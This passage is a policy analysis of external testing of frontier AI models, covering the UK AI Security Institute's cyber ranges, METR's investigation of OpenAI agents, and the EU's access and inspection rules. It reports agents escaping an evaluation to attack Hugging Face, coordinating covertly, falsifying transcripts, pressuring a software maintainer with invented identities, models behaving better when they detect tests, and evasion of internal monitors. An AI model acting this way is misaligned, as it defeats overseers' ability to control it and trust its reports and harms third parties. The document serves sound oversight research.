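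Officials had until 1 August to produce the framework and seem to have more or less met the deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finished it, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. A day later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures under discussion with the companies, as well as lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director said at the end of the month that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models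 remains hidden*.

On 4 October the president announced the "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. This puts another intelligence official near the centre of AI policy. The announcement does not in itself require any developer to hand over a model.

It is debatable how voluntary the American system is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives developers who know about it a reason to cooperate that is not in the order. Such pressure may well be effective, but companies do not know what would trigger it, and outsiders have no standard for judging the government's decision.

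### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute, AISI, in 2023. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its work covered subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Unlike a regulator, it does not approve or ban models, according to an explainer in Eastern Eye.

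AISI gets access to models through separate arrangements. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and it and CAISI each announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day in May 2026. The British and American institutes also share research and access to models under an April 2024 agreement.

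These arrangements sometimes cover more than the products that customers see. AISI has attacked frontier companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch AI agents misbehaving inside the company, to find out how easily an agent could evade them. It also publishes findings that are unfavorable to developers. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

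AISI can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The voluntary arrangements therefore matter most for closed models, which are also the most capable.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. This is the institute's best-known recent result, and it shows how much a state tester can establish when a developer cooperates.

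AISI calls such a simulation a cyber range. The new one, Zero Energy, imitates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route deliberately left for models to find, and it followed many of the defensive practices that experts recommend to real companies. Each model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without instructions on how to do so, login details or an internet connection.

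| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, newspapers that compared those five hours with the five months of construction were comparing passing a test with building one. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because OpenAI had released that model only in July, but AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

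The behaviour of the two Astra models impressed the testers as much as the score. The models investigated the network by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its safety framework. One criterion for that tier is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI checked the rating against its new test results and concluded that they support it.

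The test had considerable limits, most of which AISI disclosed itself. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network ran automated protection but had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked the latest security updates. The testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended, so the test is weaker evidence of their ability to break in from outside than of their ability to take control once inside. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human working with the model might achieve more.

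The missing safeguards are the most important limit for a regulator. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged. The test therefore measured what the model can do, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it that way. An adequacy assessment would have to cover both. The result should not be read as a verdict on the product, though AISI does test safeguards in other work.

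AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its system card, with the "Critical" rating, on 17 November, and the institute's public report followed two weeks later. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Those precautions may have been sensible, but OpenAI decided they were enough, and customers already had the model when the institute published its findings. The National Cyber Security Centre's accompanying advice was addressed to potential victims, urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

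### British legislation and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no law that would have changed this sequence. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The principles would take the form of a "Manchester Compact", which Britain plans to seek during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out the idea on 30 November, the day before AISI published its test. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The item on independent checks could matter a good deal for outside evaluation, depending on who does the checking and whether a developer may refuse. An agreement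 between governments would apply to developers only through national laws or further voluntary promises.

There is an argument for seeking agreement in the G20 before passing a British bill. The companies whose models AISI most wants to see are mainly American, and if Britain imposed a duty they disliked, the institute might lose some of its early access, at least to models not yet on sale in Britain. But the G20 includes countries with very different views on regulation, among them the United States, and waiting for them to agree could delay a bill for a long time.

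### What agreements can and cannot do

The strongest argument for the voluntary approach is that it can adapt quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's previous flagship range, a small and weakly defended network. By the end of the year, AISI had built a much harder range and two models had completed it too. A statute that named the first range as its test would have been out of date within months. CAISI could renegotiate its agreements without asking Congress, and NIST emphasises that they were written to allow a quick response to new developments.

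Expertise is a further advantage. AISI has found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and has shown that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. A less experienced tester could miss both problems and report a wrong score. Few private evaluators could call on an intelligence agency or a national cybersecurity centre for help.

Developers are more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its refusals removed if they trust the recipient to keep it secret, and a classified benchmark is hard to train for. But secrecy also means the public has to take the tester's conclusions on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Testers should be able to protect the details and still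 publish which companies take part, how long the testing lasted and whether the developer fixed what they found. AISI already publishes some of this. Even the terms of the American framework had not been made public, at least up to September.

Government testers also need oversight. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at AISI tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. To its credit, AISI disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened its security, but the episode still complicates the case for giving more evaluators models without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern about the American scheme, that federal systems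 holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves.

Because testing is voluntary, a developer may decline to take part, or take part but give the testers too little time. It may also release a model despite a bad result, and nothing in the order or in NIST's account of the agreements requires it to explain why. Developers that had agreed to be tested made fixes after earlier tests, but one that is short of money, behind its rivals and holding a model that would fail might behave differently.

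A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill may also soften its findings to keep its access. There is no public evidence that CAISI or AISI has done so, and AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks is evidence against it. The incentive still exists, and a legal right of access like the one the European Commission now has would weaken it. The voluntary agreements could continue alongside such a right. Developers would have more reason to offer access early and on good terms if they knew the state could compel it, and the state's specialists could keep working much as they do now.

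## The EU Code of Practice and the access evaluators need

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Most of the large American developers have also promised to let outsiders do part of this work, under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July. The chapter gives more detail about evaluators' access than the American and British governments have published about their own agreements, but it largely leaves the developer to decide the hardest question, how deep that access should go.

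### Legal standing and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission undertook to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, which should give them less paperwork and more predictability. Signing is not a complete defence, because adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

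A signatory can also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Withdrawing would end its commitment on outside evaluators but not its duty under the Act. Recital 114 of the Act mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a developer outside the Code could argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the practices of eight leading developers with the Code's rules on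 outside evaluators, but only four of the eight have accepted those rules. Meta and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, have not.

The chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk arising from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects it to apply to a small number of companies.

### When the Code calls for an outside evaluator

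A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or contributed to a serious incident. Every assessment has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory adds any other systemic risks it identifies.

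The developer runs its own evaluations for each risk. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, it must also "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management. It also needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security. The developer picks the evaluator but must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

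The possibility of dropping this requirement came up in earlier discussions, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The final text keeps the requirement, with two exceptions.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no other sign that its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no other known differences that would raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself and justifies it to the AI Office.

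The comparison applies to each risk separately. A model that writes much better code but scores no higher in biology would apparently need an outside evaluation for hacking and none for biological weapons. This seems a sensible use of scarce evaluators, but it depends on what the Code calls "light-weight benchmarks", which could miss new abilities that a longer evaluation would find. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

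A developer is also excused if it looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The European technology-policy institute interface had recommended a similar rule, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a failed four-week search. But interface also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, which the Code does not provide for. The Code also doesn't specify what terms the public call must offer, so a search could fail because the offer was poor, even if qualified evaluators exist.

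The results go into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The developer must include any available reports from outside evaluators, describe the access it gave them, and explain whether and how their input affected its decision. If it used no outside evaluator, it must show which exception applied.

The developer still decides whether to release a model. A signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but it judges this itself, using criteria from its own safety framework. An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous ability cannot stop the release. The AI Office should see the finding and has its own powers to inspect models, but the public may get only a summary.

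### What the Code promises evaluators

Appendix 3.5 promises outside evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Appendix 3.4, which also governs the developer's own testing teams, fills in some of the detail. Adequate access includes, "as appropriate":

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards;
- its chains of thought, meaning the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers;
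- its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs;
- gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model or its input would change the result;
- logits, the raw scores from which the model picks each next word or piece of a word.

Evaluators should also receive information such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), training data, test sets and earlier results. They need enough computing power to run and repeat long tests, and engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. The developer must not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. This partly addresses Casper and colleagues' concern about developers who know the test questions.

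The Code is more specific about time, describing "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. But the sentence begins with "For example", so the figure is better read as a benchmark than as a strict minimum.

As part of monitoring the model after release, the developer must still give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can provide this access through an online interface, on its premises or on its own hardware. It must publish its criteria for selecting applicants and must not retaliate against evaluators for good-faith work.

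Most of these promises depend on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes", but it does not define "adequate". A developer could call four weeks of black-box access adequate, while an evaluator could read the same appendix as a promise of access to activations and gradients.

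### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the wording more concrete by proposing three access levels, each matched to one of the standards in the glossary's definition of "appropriate". Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, with chains of thought, versions from different points in training, a version without refusals, and the option to switch off filters | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; system prompt and tools; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
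| AL2 | Grey-box access: further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, and the filters' responses | Tool configurations and settings; detailed methods behind internal test results | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access: activations, gradients and logits in full, training towards goals the evaluator sets, and direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; data used for safety training; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" processes |

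Log-probabilities show how much probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significant gains in ability, and AL3 for those with the largest gains, especially where the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result.

Even AL1 would have improved on common practice. Outside evaluators, for example, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AL2 has precedents. OpenAI had let some outsiders train a model further and see log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, with details of how they worked. The paper found no precedent for AL3. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for such access came from open-weight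 models.

The paper treats AL1 as the minimum for a frontier model under the Code, but this may be too low. Outside evaluations also have to meet Appendix 3.2, which calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", meaning work to bring out everything the model can do. The appendix mentions fine-tuning, or further training, as one technique. Evaluators must also at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. An evaluator confined to AL1 cannot fine-tune the model, and so would struggle to meet that standard if criminals might steal and retrain it. The paper acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation and that its own access levels are based on public information, which may understate the access some evaluators get.

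### What deeper access reveals

Log-probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour that sampling would probably miss. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 500 answers has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. The evaluator still has to think of the answer first, so this helps more with measuring known dangers than with finding unknown ones.

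Fine-tuning and white-box methods help with that search. An evaluator who can alter a model's internal activity can sometimes provoke behaviour that no ordinary prompt had produced. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because the evaluator needs fewer samples. Shallow access is harder to make up for. A hidden trigger planted in a model may be very hard to find from its outputs, even for an evaluator with plenty of documents about the model's training.

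Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes a stronger argument about tests for loss of control. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in real use. Developers have reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in their written reasoning during evaluations about whether they were being tested. A model that could both deceive people and recognise tests might pass every black-box evaluation and still misbehave after release.

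Apollo and OpenAI tested whether such recognition changes behaviour by editing the reasoning of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The first comparison suggests that an evaluator who relied on the unedited result would have underestimated the rate by almost half. An ordinary customer could not have run the experiment, because it requires the ability to rewrite the model's reasoning partway through.

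Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains some evidence of this. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's staff looked for signs of recognition in the model's activations and put the rate of unspoken awareness at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Using a later method that describes activations in ordinary language, Anthropic found signs of awareness without any explicit mention by the model 16% of the time. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals connected with recognising tests.

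These results support different levels of access. The o3 experiment needed control over the written reasoning but no view of activations or gradients, so it supports going beyond black-box access but doesn't show that evaluators need full white-box access. The Mythos Preview results are better evidence for white-box access, but they depend on tools that infer what a model represents internally, and these tools can be wrong. Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it would benefit from a rule that gave evaluators more access.

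Its most persuasive recommendation is probably parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluations used, unless the developer can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. A developer that suppresses a model's awareness of tests to get a more trustworthy result has little scientific basis for objecting when an outsider asks to do the same. Apollo also recommends giving evaluators, at a minimum, access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards.

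Deeper access is most valuable when a test finds no dangerous capability, which is also when a developer is most likely to cite the test as reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute did not need to inspect activations to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over its simulated company network, since the model did it in every run. If the model had failed, the institute would have had to ask whether the model lacked the ability, had poor tools or was holding back.

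### What outsiders received in 2026

Recent evaluations do not show a steady move towards AL3. The UK institute had four working days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, a fifth of the Code's benchmark. This suggests that evaluators of a model with the highest cyber rating still have to fit their work around a release date. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the institute had already built the test, the benchmark is only an example, and other evaluators may have had longer.

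Starting in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also gave METR non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises one of the conclusions, that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without people knowing.

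On Charnock and colleagues' scale, chains of thought belong to AL1. But METR also saw the models that staff were using and learned how the companies supervised those models, which white-box access to a released product could not have shown. The exercise went beyond the Code by including Meta, which had not signed, and by covering models in internal use. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, which may be long after staff start using it or may never happen. The exercise's weakness is that participation was voluntary, so any of the four companies can decline next time.

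### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the limits of a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could learn in six days on the company's premises.

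OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300, all with raw chains of thought. OpenAI also gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and made nine researchers available for questions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it credits for using its models, and METR spent about $400,000 worth of them.

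The additional data improved the findings. For example, the team had assumed that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. If the team had stopped after two days, it would have unknowingly published a less accurate account.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them rather than to steal the answers. METR needed the agents' chains of thought to judge this, because the same intrusion could have served either aim. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment.

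The biggest gap was that METR could not use the model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted this internal research model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR could read what those agents had written but could not rerun the model under different conditions to see what would have changed its behaviour. It could request data from OpenAI but not search the company's systems directly. It also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then gained administrative control of the computers that hosted it.

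OpenAI restricted the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR therefore did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned remedies were sufficient. The scope also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI covered the events before and after the attack in its own 37-page report. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

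Time was also limited. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and METR judged that people could not have analysed them unaided in the time available. It gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had supplied the other 5% or so of the agents. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. These problems are a good reason to give evaluators more time and a choice of analysis models from different developers.

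OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR kept the right to describe the scope and general terms of its work. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A footnote is more troubling. In it, METR explains that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right to return would have had less reason to worry about discouraging developers.

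Commenters on the LessWrong forum disagreed about how to judge the exercise described in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One argued that the report should not be called independent when OpenAI controlled the scope, the redactions and any future invitation, and suggested that the law should compel access after sufficiently serious incidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate. Both are right about the facts. OpenAI gave METR more access than it had to, but that access was still at OpenAI's discretion.

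European law would not necessarily have helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says that the main model in the attack never was. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale, so the market condition does not exclude it. For a model on the market, a serious incident can oblige a signatory of the Code to repeat its risk assessment, with an outside evaluation unless an exception applies. But that evaluation would be a new test of the model, and the Code does not entitle the evaluator to the logs and staff interviews that METR needed to reconstruct what had happened.

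### The developers' case for narrower access

Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. The Frontier Model Forum would give evaluators only the minimum information they need, and this position is most defensible for the deepest kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues report that an evaluator with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A skilled evaluator with activations and gradients might reconstruct some of the model's internal parameters, possibly even its weights. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version without refusals to mount a cyberattack, a danger that has grown as models have become better at hacking.

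Longer evaluations also place a greater burden on developers. Their staff must set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work, and the people who understand the model best are usually busy preparing its release. An evaluation of twenty business days may delay that release, or the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the findings describe a version that customers never use.

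Giving evaluators earlier versions of the model during training, as AL1 provides, should shorten the delay but wouldn't remove it. Evaluators could build and debug their tests before the final version is ready, then repeat the most important ones on it.

Developers can also reduce the security risk without refusing access. An evaluator can run many grey-box and some white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site, as METR did at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" with such precautions. They are more cautious about AL3, partly because some tools for studying a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

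Restricting access to gradients and detailed training data therefore looks reasonable, at least until an evaluator has shown that it can protect them. The case is much weaker for raw chains of thought, which four large developers have already shown to METR, and for fine-tuning, which OpenAI has allowed some outsiders to do. Secrecy is also a weak reason to give an evaluator four days instead of 20, because an evaluator that can keep information confidential for a week can usually do so for a month.

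The AI Office could settle some of this without rewriting the Code, which it must review at least every two years. The European Commission has said the Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts, and Apollo Research wants such guidance to define state-of-the-art access. The Office should also know more about current practice than anyone else, because signatories must describe in every Model Report the access they gave outside evaluators. Evaluators negotiating with a developer would benefit from the same information, but the full reports are generally confidential.

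## The European Commission's power to inspect models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and to fine a developer that refuses. The EU AI Act's duties had already applied to developers for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them. The Commission does not need the developer's consent, which the British and American testing arrangements require. It also chooses the outside evaluator, whereas the Code of Practice leaves that choice to the developer.

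Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. The rules cover any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. According to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, the Commission can fine a company for withholding information or blocking an evaluation, even if it has broken no other rule.

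### How a case starts

The Commission can begin by using Article 91 to request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they supply.

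Outsiders can prompt the Commission to investigate. A business that builds products on a model can complain that the developer has broken the rules, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The scientific panel, which started work in June 2026, is probably a more important source of such prompts. The Commission says the panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for 24 months at a time. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is a member.

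Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification as one with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Article 18 of the panel's rules requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. Independent researchers outside the panel have no right to demand access.

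### What inspectors can reach

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do so to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents have left that unclear, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The first kind of evaluation resembles a compliance audit with model testing added, while the second can come closer to an adequacy assessment.

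The Act is brief about access. It mentions source code, APIs (the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model) and other "appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission supplied the detail in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include:

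- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The list is not exhaustive, though the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. This access goes beyond the deepest of the three levels Charnock and colleagues proposed for evaluators under the Code, and it gives legal force to something like the parity Apollo Research wanted. METR could not search OpenAI's systems when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but an inspector with an employee's access presumably could. METR's biggest problem, that OpenAI had deactivated the main model, would be harder to fix. The Commission would have to argue that "not limited to" employees' access allows it to have a model switched back on.

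A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, which should stop a developer from meeting the demand with a connection too slow to be useful.

The Commission may require the developer to disable logging of inspectors' activity as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret, but it also removes one way for the developer to notice that an inspector has copied something, at a time when outsiders may have access to its weights. To address this concern, the regulation imposes confidentiality duties and requires the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, though developers may not find these measures very reassuring.

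When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the experts have had with the developer under inspection, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. It only has to take these ties "into account", so they don't automatically disqualify anyone. This flexibility is probably unavoidable for now, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models have often gained it as developers' employees or contractors, and a strict ban would exclude many of them.

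### Measures and fines

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer reduce that risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

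Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an information request properly, fails to carry out a requested measure, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The regulatory news service MLex (2026) quotes the technology lawyer Barry Scannell as saying that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers ultimately amount to fines. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Article 93, which expressly mentions restriction and withdrawal. His second is better supported, because the articles on measures and fines give the Commission no direct means of switching off a model, so a very rich developer could in principle pay the fines and continue operating.

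The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Article 101 authorises the Commission to write detailed procedures for cases that may end in a fine, but neither it nor Article 93 mentions interim measures, so a developer might challenge this power in court.

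### From the March draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of June, according to PPC Land (2026), but did so about three weeks late. The draft already contained the broad access powers. In *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the law firm CMS contrasted them with the tight limits on how developers could defend themselves. The final text still limits that defence, capping a developer's written reply at 50 pages, excluding annexes, and requiring a font size of at least 12 points.

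The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported the access powers, the rule on logging and the interim measures. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), also contained seven recommendations. The Commission seems to have adopted only parts of the first recommendation.

| What the institute asked for | What the final text does |
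|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for experts, including declarations of interest and a 12-month bar on joining a developer afterwards | Requires a declaration and lets the Commission end an appointment, but has no bar on later jobs |
| Interim measures that clearly apply to models already on sale and remain available after proceedings open | Provides for them only before proceedings open, and does not mention models already on sale |
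| Confidentiality for businesses that complain about a developer | Gives their identity no explicit protection |
| Rules for periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies | Mentions such payments without grounds, procedure or maximum |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for civil society to submit evidence | Provides for neither |
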